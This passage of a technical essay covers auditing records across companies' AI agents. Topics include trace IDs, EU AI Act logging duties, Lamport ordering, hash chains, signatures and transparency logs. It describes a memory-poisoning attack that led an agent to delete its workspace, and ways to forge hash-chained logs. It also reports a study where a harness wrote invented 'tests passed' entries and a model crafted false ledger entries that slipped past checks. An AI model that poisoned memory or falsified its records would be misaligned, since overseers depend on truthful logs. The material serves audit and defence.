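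They also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. A would then have B's record of the payment check before any dispute began. But B still writes those records itself, so A has to trust B more than it would with an independent store.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture does not help if C refuses to record what happened or if all three companies agree on a false account.

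### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to turn this architecture into standards. In May 2026 they proposed a working group, and on 22 May Kühlewind requested a session to discuss it. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), was for up to two hours and an expected audience of about 100. The group would produce an architecture, common formats for audit records, extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and deployment advice. It would leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

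The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July without giving a reason in the request's public history. People had raised several concerns, including overlap with existing work. In an email exchange preserved by Brooks (2026), Thomas Fossati of Linaro saw "quite a lot of overlap" with at least four IETF groups, which work on OAuth, software identity (WIMSE), transparency logs (SCITT) and attestation (RATS). He called this both good and bad and suggested telling those groups about the plan. When asked about identity, Kühlewind replied that the new group would define no identity mechanisms of its own, and she added a sentence to the charter saying so. In her request, she also listed the overlapping groups and named a common data model for records as the only entirely new thing required.

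That answer seems reasonable, because none of the four groups is responsible for defining what a record of an agent's purchase should contain, and Proposition 1 shows why someone should be. But a group that depends on the others' work will have to wait for them to finish the parts that are incomplete.

Sweeney, an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials, objected that the charter covered too little. Many shops do not support OAuth and recognise a customer only by a login cookie, so an agent that buys there has no token to carry the audit context. He asked for a form of evidence that works with any login method. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but the problem is real. If the user's parts had come from a small web shop, the shop would have had no record of the delegation.

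AUDIT got its session in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. According to the IETF agenda, the organisers scheduled three use cases followed by half an hour of open discussion of the scope and charter, and allowed no presentations of draft solutions. Flanagan confirms that the session took place but reports no decision. A session like this cannot create a working group, since the IETF's steering group has to approve a charter afterwards. Even with quick approval, a finished standard would be years away, so companies that deploy agents now will have to agree on their own fields.

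### What the EU AI Act requires

The law gives little guidance on which fields to record. The three articles of the EU AI Act that deal with logs apply only to high-risk systems.

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Builders of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who put the system on the market | Keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
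| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | The same, for the logs under their control |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, companies choose which fields to record.

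Sharif describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The Commission's 2021 proposal had similar wording, but the final article has no such requirement. The draft also says the Act applies in full from 2 August 2026, but the EU had already postponed the high-risk duties when revision 01 came out. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

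An agent that buys machine parts is probably not high-risk, since ordinary purchasing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If A's agent also assessed whether the user was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that part of the system would be high-risk. Even then, each company would only have to keep the logs under its own control. The Act would not require A, B and C to use the same order number or to give one another's auditors access.

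Technical standards may eventually add detail. Sharif maps the format to two, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging for AI systems and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. The European text is a draft, as the "pr" indicates, and ISO/IEC 24970 was still a draft in 2025, so a contract that refers to either should name the exact version.

Payment law may matter more than AI law for the disputed order. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the EU's payment services directive among the rules that require companies to attribute and authorise transactions. Biometric Update's article *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a payments lawyer's view that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Delegation law is older, but lawmakers wrote it for human representatives such as estate agents. The article concludes that the industry still has to work out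 which evidence to require, and when.

### Full text, typed fields or hashes

A can keep the user's request in full, extract a few typed fields from it, or store only its hash.

| What A keeps | Can a program check the €500 limit? | Can an auditor see whether A misread the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Only after a person or model interprets it | Yes |
| Typed fields (500, EUR, "total") | Yes | No |
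| A hash | No | Only if someone produces the original text |

Sharif favours hashes to protect privacy. The optional fields `input_hash` and `output_hash` record hashes of the agent's input and output instead of the text itself. An auditor can use them to confirm that agent B received the message agent A sent. If the user kept a copy of the request, the auditor can also check that it matches the hash in A's log.

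An auditor cannot learn from a hash what the text meant, or even roughly what it was about. "€500 in total" and "€500 total" have different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't show that anyone changed the meaning. It may not even show that the wording changed, because one company might have hashed the bare text and the other the whole JSON message. Most importantly, somebody still has to supply the original. If only A has the text, the company most likely to be at fault controls the evidence against it. If A loses the text, the hash still proves that a request existed, but the auditor can't determine what the limit was.

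For sensitive material, Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a record to contain a hash while the content is stored elsewhere under the company's control. Anything that has to stay in the record can be encrypted for a particular auditor. For example, A could store the user's words separately from the typed limit and link the two with a hash.

Storage volume is a fairly weak reason for keeping only hashes. If B handles 10,000 orders a day with 20 records each, records of 2 KB take up 400 MB a day, or about 73 GB over six months. At 64 KB per record, the maximum Sharif's draft recommends, the six-month total is about 2.3 TB, which is still manageable for a company of that size.

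Full conversations take up more space because agents usually send the whole conversation to the model again at each step. If each of 20 steps adds 5 KB, the new text comes to 100 KB. A log that saves the complete input of every step stores this much instead:

$$5 + 10 + 15 + \dots + 100 = 5 \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 1{,}050 \text{ KB}$$

B can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash, which saves space while keeping the full text.

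### Erasing personal data

Full text usually contains personal data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies may keep such data only as long as their purpose requires, and Article 17 gives people a right to have it erased. Exceptions include data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. A can therefore keep the user's request while the €5,000 is in dispute, but it cannot keep every customer's conversations forever in case one proves useful.

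Sharif suggests keeping a hash of erased content in the log, computed from the full content before any redaction. Anyone who later produces the content can then show that it existed at the time. But a hash can reveal short, predictable text. Suppose the erased text was "Buy ten parts for at most €500 in total", and an outsider knows everything except the amount. An ordinary laptop can hash the sentence with every whole-euro amount up to €10,000 in under a second and find the one that matches. It is risky to treat a hash as anonymous as long as someone can link it to a person in this way.

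Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents the guessing, provided that A stores the value separately and deletes it along with the text. But once the value is gone, nobody can check the fingerprint, which removes the benefit Sharif wanted. Any fingerprint that can still confirm the true text after erasure can also confirm a correct guess. For routine orders, A should delete the random value. For disputed orders, A has grounds to keep the text itself, so it doesn't need the fingerprint.

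The surrounding data can be revealing too. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that a receipt discloses when an interaction took place, even if the record behind it holds only a hash. Shared identifiers can also show other companies how large a workflow is and who took part. In the first version of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier when a request leaves a company. Only the company that sent the request could then look up the names, so an auditor would depend on that company to keep the list.

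### How long to keep each field

Proposition 1 applies to old logs as well as new ones, because deleting a field has the same effect as never recording it. If $t_i(f)$ is the time for which company $i$ keeps field $f$, then a rule remains decidable for at most

$$T_\pi = \min_{f \in F_\pi} \; \max_i \; t_i(f)$$

Auditors can check a rule only while at least one company still has each field the rule depends on. Suppose C keeps the amount charged for 24 months and B keeps it for 12, but only A has the user's limit and deletes it after 6. After six months, C can still prove the €5,000 charge, but nobody can prove that it was too high, so C's extra 18 months of storage don't help the user.

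The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems is too short for payments. The EU's payment services directive gives customers up to 13 months after the debit to report an unauthorised payment, and claims for breach of contract can often be brought years later. All three companies could sensibly keep a small set of typed fields (the limit, the amounts, the approvals and the order number) for as long as a claim is possible. They could delete full conversations much sooner, perhaps after the 13 months.

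The contract should also cover disputes that begin shortly before records are due to be deleted. When the user complains, A should suspend deletion for that order and tell B and C to do the same. Otherwise, B and C may not know about the complaint, and B could delete its record of its payment check while A is still responding to the user.

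## Joining separate records into one history

Even if all three companies keep all their records, an auditor starts with three separate files and has to work out which entries belong to the same order and which came first. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar gap on live screens, where no single view shows a whole chain of tool calls once it crosses from one agent to another. For the disputed order, the entries might show a purchase that took just over two seconds, since B had the price on file.

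| | Event | Identifiers in the log | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A sends the order | Message a-0417 | 10:14:01.600 |
| b1 | B receives the order | Message a-0417, order 0417 | 10:14:01.750 |
| b2 | B checks the price against the limit | Order 0417 | 10:14:02.311 |
| b3 | B sends a payment request | Order 0417, request 7 | 10:14:02.400 |
| c1 | C receives the payment request | Request 7 | 10:14:00.500 |
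| c2 | C charges €5,000 | Payment c-88120 | 10:14:01.400 |
| c3 | C sends a confirmation | Request 7, payment c-88120 | 10:14:01.500 |
| b4 | B receives the confirmation | Order 0417, payment c-88120 | 10:14:03.870 |

A and C have no identifier in common. An auditor can get from A's message to C's charge only through B's log, which links the message ID to the order number and the order number to the payment reference. If C had refused the payment, there would be no payment reference, and only the request ID would connect B's entry with C's. But Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a request ID to differ only from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, so B could use 7 again a minute later. The auditor can't group requests by connection either, because MCP allows unrelated requests to share one.

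### Trace identifiers and spans

The usual solution is a correlation identifier, a value that each program copies into the next message so that records of the same work can be matched. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines one that fits in a single line:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The line, called `traceparent`, has four parts. The first is the version. The long second part is the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole job. The third part identifies the operation that made the call, and the last shows whether the caller is recording the trace.

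Tracing software calls each timed operation a span. When B receives A's order, it starts a new span, records A's span as the parent, and puts its own span ID in the third part before it calls C. An auditor who collects all the spans with one trace ID can then rebuild the tree:

```
A: handle the user's request
└─ A: send the order to B
   └─ B: buy ten parts
      ├─ B: check the limit
      └─ B: call C's payment tool
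         └─ C: charge €5,000
```

The tree begins where the first company starts the trace. If A starts the trace only when its assistant contacts B, the tree doesn't include the user's words "€500 in total".

OpenTelemetry supplies software for recording spans, and its conventions for AI agents include common names for operations, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and for attributes of the agent and the model. But the conventions have no standard attribute for a spending limit, and recording message text is optional, so a default trace of the order would probably omit "up to €500 each".

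Not everyone uses these names. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for gateways that carry agents' traffic, lists older conventions that are still in use, such as OpenInference. Even identical names may not be enough. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that records with the same structure can still differ in meaning. For example, A and B might disagree on whether `maxTotal` includes tax.

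### What MCP and A2A provide

MCP's current specification reserves the names of three optional fields in a request's metadata: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for vendors' own data, and `baggage` for other values, such as an order number. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule, the names had to be fixed because a trace would break if one program looked for `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. With common names, a trace can follow a tool call from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post.

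However, passing on an identifier does not create a record. MCP's Ruby software kit leaves the trace values untouched but does not include OpenTelemetry (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*). Kludex (2026) proposed a change to the Python kit that creates a client span and a server span for each request, but saves neither until the operator sets up OpenTelemetry. B could therefore send a valid trace ID with every payment and still have no saved trace.

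A2A's documentation recommends that agents pass trace identifiers in their HTTP headers. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* also recommends logging at both client and server, which gives an auditor both the sender's and the receiver's record of each message.

The A2A Traceability extension goes further by returning a record of the work itself. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent produces a `ResponseTrace`, a list of steps in which each step is a call to a tool or to another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its list can go inside the caller's. B's reply to A could then include a step for the call to C's payment tool, which A would otherwise never see. It might also include B's calls to suppliers, which B may prefer to keep private.

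Aion publishes a different A2A extension, also called Traceability, in which trace identifiers travel only from client to server and servers should not return trace data in their replies. The companies instead match their records in a shared logging system. "Supports traceability" on B's Agent Card could mean either extension, so A should check the extension's full address.

### When C's clock runs two seconds slow

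Computer clocks drift, and the software that synchronises them can fail. In the table above, C's clock is two seconds slow. If the auditor sorts all eight entries by time, C appears to charge the user 0.2 seconds before A sends the order. The auditor might suspect C of making a charge nobody requested. B also seems to be at fault, because its limit check appears almost a second after the payment it was supposed to precede.

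In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without trusting the clocks. Events within one program happen in the order the program recorded them, and a message must be sent before it is received. Chaining these two facts together gives an order across companies. Here B sent the payment request (b3) before C received it (c1), and C sent the confirmation (c3) before B received it (b4), so the only possible order is:

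$$a_1 \to b_1 \to b_2 \to b_3 \to c_1 \to c_2 \to c_3 \to b_4$$

The charge came after both the order and B's check. The auditor can establish this sequence only if they know that b3 and c1 concern the same request, so the identifiers have to come first. The entries must also be genuine.

The same two messages show how wrong C's clock was. Let $\delta$ be the number of seconds by which it lagged behind B's. C received the request after B sent it, so $0.5 + \delta > 2.4$. C sent the confirmation before B received it, so $1.5 + \delta < 3.87$. Together these give:

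$$1.9 < \delta < 2.37$$

The auditor can now place the charge between 10:14:03.300 and 10:14:03.770 on B's clock, even without knowing the exact error.

Lamport's rule cannot order two events when no chain of messages connects them. Suppose A recorded that the user cancelled at 10:14:03.500, but A's cancellation message reached B only after the payment. Even if A's and B's clocks agreed perfectly, the logs would not show whether the user cancelled before C made the charge, because 10:14:03.500 lies inside the range for the charge. The auditor would need better clocks to decide, or the contract could specify that a cancellation counts only once C has received it.

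### How joining fails

Several faults can break a joined history, and some of them look alike at first.

| Fault | How it shows | What an auditor can try |
|---|---|---|
| A server on the way drops the identifier | C's entries start a new trace with no parent | Match the payment references |
| A company keeps only a sample of its traces | Spans are missing, though the payment is in the accounts | Use the accounts and other unsampled records |
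| B retries a payment | Two requests have different IDs but the same order number | Check how the first attempt ended |
| B does several things at once | Spans with the same parent overlap in time | Treat them as unordered unless a message links them |
| C won't share its log | B's payment request has no matching entry at C | Use B's copies and the user's bank statement |

An identifier can be lost in transit or ignored on arrival. In a proposed fix for kagent, which runs AI agents on Kubernetes, the developer syn-zhu (2026) reports that kagent's controller discards HTTP headers, including `traceparent`. The fix routes traffic around the controller and sets up the agents' own software to read the header. Companies should test for both problems by sending a trial order through the whole chain and checking that all three logs contain its trace ID.

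Sampling works well for monitoring performance, since a small share of requests is enough to show that a service has become slow, but it works poorly for disputes. If A, B and C each keep a random 10% of traces and choose independently, all three will keep the trace for only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of orders. Some systems wait until a trace is complete and keep those with errors or long delays, but this wouldn't help here because the €5,000 purchase was quick and produced no error. The companies should exempt payments from sampling.

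Retries are easy to confuse with normal MCP traffic, because B also repeats its request when it answers a question from C. They differ in the first result, which is marked "input required" if C asked a question and is missing if the connection broke. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a retry gets a new request ID, so B should give all its attempts the same order number and also number each attempt.

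Parallel work is also hard to record, because a span has only one parent. If B's agent asks two suppliers for prices at once and then chooses, both quotes contribute to the decision, but the tree can show at most one of them as the decision's parent. OpenTelemetry allows extra links between spans for such cases, but B's developers must add them.

A refusal to share logs is easiest to detect when it comes from an agent in the middle of a chain. If B withholds its log, C's span still contains the ID of the missing parent span. If C is the last agent and withholds its log, the only evidence of its involvement is B's record of the call, with no matching span from C.

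### Where to bring the records together

Companies can send their records to a shared collector, return them inside messages, or exchange them when someone asks.

| | Shared collector | Inside messages | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the history is available | Almost immediately | When the reply arrives | After a complaint |
| Who sees the records | Whoever runs the collector | The company that made the call | Only the parties to the dispute |
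| Main weakness | Reveals every company's business to one operator | A lost reply loses the record too | A company may refuse or have deleted its records |

A shared collector is the obvious choice within one company, but it is harder to justify between A, B and C because B would have to let an outsider watch all its customers' purchases. Exchanging records on request reveals less and is probably the best default between firms, as long as the contract requires it and every record includes both the trace ID and the order number.

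Each reply should still include a few facts, such as the total charged. A could then catch the overspending within seconds, perhaps before the parts shipped, without access to B's full log.

### "Sent after" and "caused by"

Lamport's rule shows which events could have influenced a later one, but not which ones did. Suppose B's agent received a supplier's newsletter a minute before it paid for the parts. The newsletter would qualify as a possible influence, but the agent would have made the same payment without it. By contrast, if A's message had contained "€500 in total", the agent would probably have stopped or asked a question.

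To get closer to causes, *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds a graph of agents' actions with three kinds of link. The first joins consecutive actions by the same agent, and the second joins the sending of a message to its receipt. Both follow Lamport's rule. The third joins an action that produced data to the action that used it. Starting from an error, the program follows the links backwards and ranks earlier actions by how likely each is to be the root cause, which Wang defines as the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error.

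Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 synthetic failures in ten fields, including customer service and financial trading. Each failure had 8 to 15 actions and one inserted mistake. AgentTrace ranked the mistaken action first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, a model from 2023 that read the full log. AgentTrace took an average of 0.12 seconds per case, and GPT-4 took 8.3.

The graph contributed less to this result than it seems. Features based on an action's position, such as how early it came, reached 87.3% alone, while those based on the graph's structure reached 34.5%. Wang had put 60% of the mistakes in the second or third step, which favours a method that tends to pick early steps. Wang argues that early planning errors also do the most damage in real systems, and reports 92.7% accuracy for mistakes in step seven or later. But the paper's failure analysis lists eight misses among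 these late mistakes. The test had about 55 of them, so the accuracy would be closer to 85%.

Only the data links record more than "sent after". They made up 12% of the total, and Wang did not test the method without them. Data links may also be harder to draw when the agent is a language model. A program can track a field such as `maxTotal` from one step to the next, but a model receives its whole prompt at once. If the newsletter and A's order were both in the prompt, a simple data link would join both to the payment.

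*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a graph format that also records things that last longer than a single trace, such as tools, prompts and long-term memory. In one test, an attacker got an agent to store a file-deletion command in its memory as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its workspace. Ordinary traces would show the two sessions as unrelated, but the graph connects them through the stored memory. Stored memory could also matter for the order. If A's assistant had saved "this customer sets limits per item" months earlier, a trace that began with the user's latest request would not explain where "each" came from.

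Li and colleagues staged four attack scenarios on OpenClaw, an agent program that can use files, email and other tools, and traced the attack path in each. They report no error rates, so the tests do not show how often the method would miss an attack or blame an attack on the wrong component. The method also needs detailed records from inside each agent, including its goals and reasoning, and assumes that nobody has tampered with them. A could build such a graph of its own assistant, but B would be unlikely to hand over the records needed to build one. The ten audit rules are designed to detect attacks and abuse, such as poisoned memory or a malicious tool, so they would probably not flag an honest mistake like A's. An auditor could still use the graph to trace the word "each" back to the step where it first appeared.

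## Making the records hard to falsify

Joining the companies' records helps only if the entries are genuine, and A has a reason to alter its own. By changing "each" to "in total" in its log, A could shift the blame to B. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Having outsiders hold or witness the log adds protection beyond these four levels.

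| Protection | What it prevents or exposes | What A could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Editable log | Nothing | Change "each" to "in total" without a trace |
| Append-only log | Edits and deletions through the normal software | Have an administrator switch the restriction off |
| Hash chain | A change to one record, if the later records stay as they were | Recompute all the later hashes |
| Signed records | Changes by anyone who lacks A's key | Change a record and sign it again |
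| Log that outsiders hold or witness | Any change after the record entered the log | Enter a false record, or leave one out |

### Three records in a hash chain

Sharif computes the `prev_hash` field, which links each record to the one before it, as follows:

$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\text{record}(N-1)))$$

SHA-256 is a common hash function. JCS is a fixed way of writing out a JSON record, so an extra space or a different order of fields doesn't change the hash. Suppose A's log holds these three records of the order, with shortened and invented hashes:

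| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User to A: ten parts, at most €500 in total | – | 7c1e |
| 2 | A to B: ten parts, up to €500 each | 7c1e | 93fa |
| 3 | B to A: ten parts bought for €5,000 | 93fa | 2b60 |

After the complaint, A changes "each" to "in total" in record 2. The hash of record 2 becomes d408, but record 3 still contains 93fa, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

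A can hide the change by writing d408 into record 3. The hash of record 3 then becomes e715, but no later record contains the old value, so the whole chain passes the check. In a longer log, A would have to recompute every record after the change. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events per second on a single processor core, and at that speed A could rebuild a day's log of 200,000 records in under five seconds.

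The chain therefore needs an anchor, a copy of its latest hash that A cannot change. If A had sent 2b60 to a time-stamping service on the evening of the order, the auditor would see that the chain now ends in e715 instead and know that someone had altered it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that chains every decision on an agent's tool calls, and acknowledges that if someone with full access rewrites the whole log, only an outside anchor can reveal it.

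An anchor protects only the entries that came before it. If A anchors its log at midnight, it can rewrite the day's entries until then. The anchor also doesn't show which record changed or what it used to contain, so the auditor still has to get the original words from B.

The last record in a chain is the easiest to falsify. No record follows record 3, so A can change or delete it without breaking a link. Sharif's draft addresses this with a closing record that contains one hash computed from all the links in the session, and recommends storing that hash in a separate append-only system.

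Lawful deletion breaks the chain too. In Sharif's draft, a company that erases a record leaves a placeholder with the original's hash, and the checking software accepts the break. A could use this rule to erase record 2 and cite data protection as the reason. The auditor would see that a record was gone but could not read it. *aiAuthZ* avoids the break by chaining hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so erasing the content leaves the chain intact. The system also adds an entry for the erasure.

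### What a signature adds

Signatures stop an intruder or a hosting company from rewriting A's chain, because neither has A's key, but A can still write "in total" and sign the record again. Nian and colleagues place signed records on their highest level regardless of who holds the key, so a log that A alone writes, signs and stores would reach that level.

Designs differ on where to keep the signing key. In the Agent Receipts specification, the agent's platform signs a receipt for each action. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that this leaves the key with the operator. *InterSAGE* (2026) keeps the key in a kernel, a protected layer beneath the agent, so the agent's code cannot forge a signature. The paper claims that a valid signature shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, but this fails if someone has compromised the kernel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*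 (2026) more modestly claims that a signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened.

That commitment matters once someone else has a copy. Suppose B has kept A's signed message with "€500 each", and A later produces a signed copy of the same message with "€500 in total". The two signatures prove that A signed two versions of one message.

### Transparency logs and witnesses

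Users of a transparency log can check that old entries have not changed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publicly records the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates.

The log arranges its records in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. The root depends on every record. To prove that A's order is in a log of eight records, the log's operator supplies three hashes: one for the neighbouring record, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other four records. The auditor combines them with the hash of the order and checks that the result equals the root. For $n$ records, the proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes, so a log of a million records needs 20, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows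 that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

The operator could still show different people different logs, which is known as a split view. B might see a log with "each" while the auditor sees one with "in total", and all the proofs in both would be valid. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this risk and wanted users to compare roots with one another, but left the method for later work. *NovaFabric* instead has several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. An honest witness won't sign a root that conflicts with one it has already signed, so the operator would need dishonest witnesses to create a split view.

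SCITT does something similar for signed statements about products and software. The IETF published the design as a proposed standard in June, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). An issuer signs a statement, a transparency service adds it to a log, and the issuer gets a receipt that others can check. A could register its order this way and send the receipt to B. The architecture covers statements with a single issuer, so B's acceptance would be a separate entry.

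There is no agreed way yet to use SCITT for agents. *Notarized Agents* found no working group draft that applied it to agents' tool calls. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a draft on receipts for agent sessions as a related document, but not as the group's own work.

A receipt doesn't show that the entry is true. If A registered "€500 in total" while sending "€500 each" to B, the log would preserve the false version, and the auditor would need B's copy to discover the difference.

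### Why a valid log can be incomplete

None of these protections reveals an event that A never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with blockchain anchors to protect the events that reach the recorder, but ensuring that every event reaches it is explicitly not one of its goals.

Zhao and colleagues prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that signatures and anchors cannot close this gap. Suppose A claims that users approved all of its assistant's purchases in November. If the assistant made 40 approved purchases and an unapproved one that it never logged, its log, including the signatures and anchors, would look the same as if it had made only the 40. As with a missing field, no method that reads only this log can confirm the claim.

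Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. One authenticated purchase is enough to disprove it if a complete list of approvals contains no approval for that purchase. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record from outside A that would include every purchase. C's list of charges would qualify if A's assistant could pay only through C.

An extra entry in the outside record does not prove that the agent hid something. In an invented example from the same paper, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes verification, but the mail server recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person using the same account may have. Zhao and colleagues leave the case undecided until another record shows who sent the email. A should therefore give its assistant an account that no person uses.

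### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well outsiders can check an agent's record. The study examined harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tool calls and also write its log. In a dispute, that log is often the only account of what the agent did.

They first had language models read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and look for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The models cited lines of code and found no such record in any framework. Thirteen kept nothing suitable, and three kept an append-only log that the software itself wrote. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one.

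Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) twice on each of 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated real software failures with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The researchers then repeated the runs with models from two other companies, but the main test with the third company's model used only three of the harnesses.

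In a test of hash chains, one was added to aider, which was then made to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because it detects only changes made after a record is written, and these records were false when aider wrote them.

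#### How well readers detected changes

Three models and a group of people then read the records without being told which ones had been changed. With each record, they also saw the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code. Each altered record had one entry removed, rewritten or invented. The researchers made the alterations subtle enough that a model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one.

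| Reader | Named the fault in the software | Called altered records altered | Called clean records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Naming the fault was much easier for the models than noticing an alteration. Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also raised a false alarm on two in five clean records, so an auditor couldn't rely on its warnings. The models also overstated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

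Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 records with the invented statement, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 11 of 14 records of each kind, so its answers did not help tell them apart. Neither model could distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones.

#### Comparison with an independent record

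As a remedy, they tested a second record, which they call a ledger. Software outside the harness logged every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared the two records, classifying anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the harness's record and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite.

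For the main test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It found no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 clean records.

It did report omissions in 15 of those clean records, and the omissions were real. SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent through SWE-agent, 37 were missing from the saved records, even though nobody had attacked the software and the records looked complete.

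The researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, which brought the totals to 116 of 122 alterations caught and no false alarms on 140 clean records. Five of the 116 were counted only after the researchers corrected the scoring after the runs, because the original script misread one harness's database export.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. None of the 65 entries with new text passed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did. A one-line fix after the first 50 attempts would have stopped the repeats in the next 50, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

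In a harder case, the harness reported a failed test as passed both to the model and in its own record, so the logged messages contained the same false result. The ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred.

#### Limits of the study

The study's main limit is that it covers only single agents. The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, and no agent passed work to another company. The method also checks only whether a record is faithful, so for the disputed order it would confirm that A's model wrote "each" without showing that this was a mistake.

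The researchers ran the ledger themselves and kept the harness from writing to it, but a company that ran both could change both. As an outside check, they suggest comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of the calls. In the main test, those copies matched the ledger on all 708 calls. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

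### Signed messages and receipts between companies

When two companies exchange messages, each can keep an independent record of what the other sent. A signs its order and sends it to B. B checks the signature, stores the order and returns a signed receipt that contains the order's hash. B and C do the same with the payment request and the confirmation. *Notarized Agents* describes a receipt format that supports part of this by letting an MCP server sign its responses with its own key.

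Each company then holds evidence that the other cannot take back.

| Later claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A claims it wrote "in total" | B has A's signed order with "each" |
| B claims it never got the order | A has B's signed receipt |
| B claims A allowed €600 each | B cannot produce an order for €600 with A's signature |
| C claims B requested €6,000 | B has C's receipt for a request of €5,000 |

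*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a complete system built on this principle for computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a secure record of the messages it sends and receives, and other computers check that record as witnesses. The system guarantees that if a faulty computer's behaviour affects a correct one, the others eventually detect the fault and can prove which computer caused it. It also guarantees that a correct computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. In the order example, B could prove that A had changed its message, and A could not convincingly accuse B of ignoring a limit that A never sent.

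PeerReview's witnesses also feed the recorded messages into a reference copy of the program and compare the results. This works when the same input always gives the same output. A witness could recheck B's multiplication of €500 by ten this way, but A's language model might choose different words the second time.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) therefore bases its definition of non-repudiation for agents on what the system logged at the time, not on a rerun. For every action of a chosen kind, the record must establish which agent acted, the action's input and output, and its place in the sequence. If anyone, including the operator, denies or changes any of these, a check must fail. Signed receipts with sequence numbers can achieve this for messages between A and B, but not for what A's assistant does inside A, such as reading the user's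 request.

#### When receipts fail

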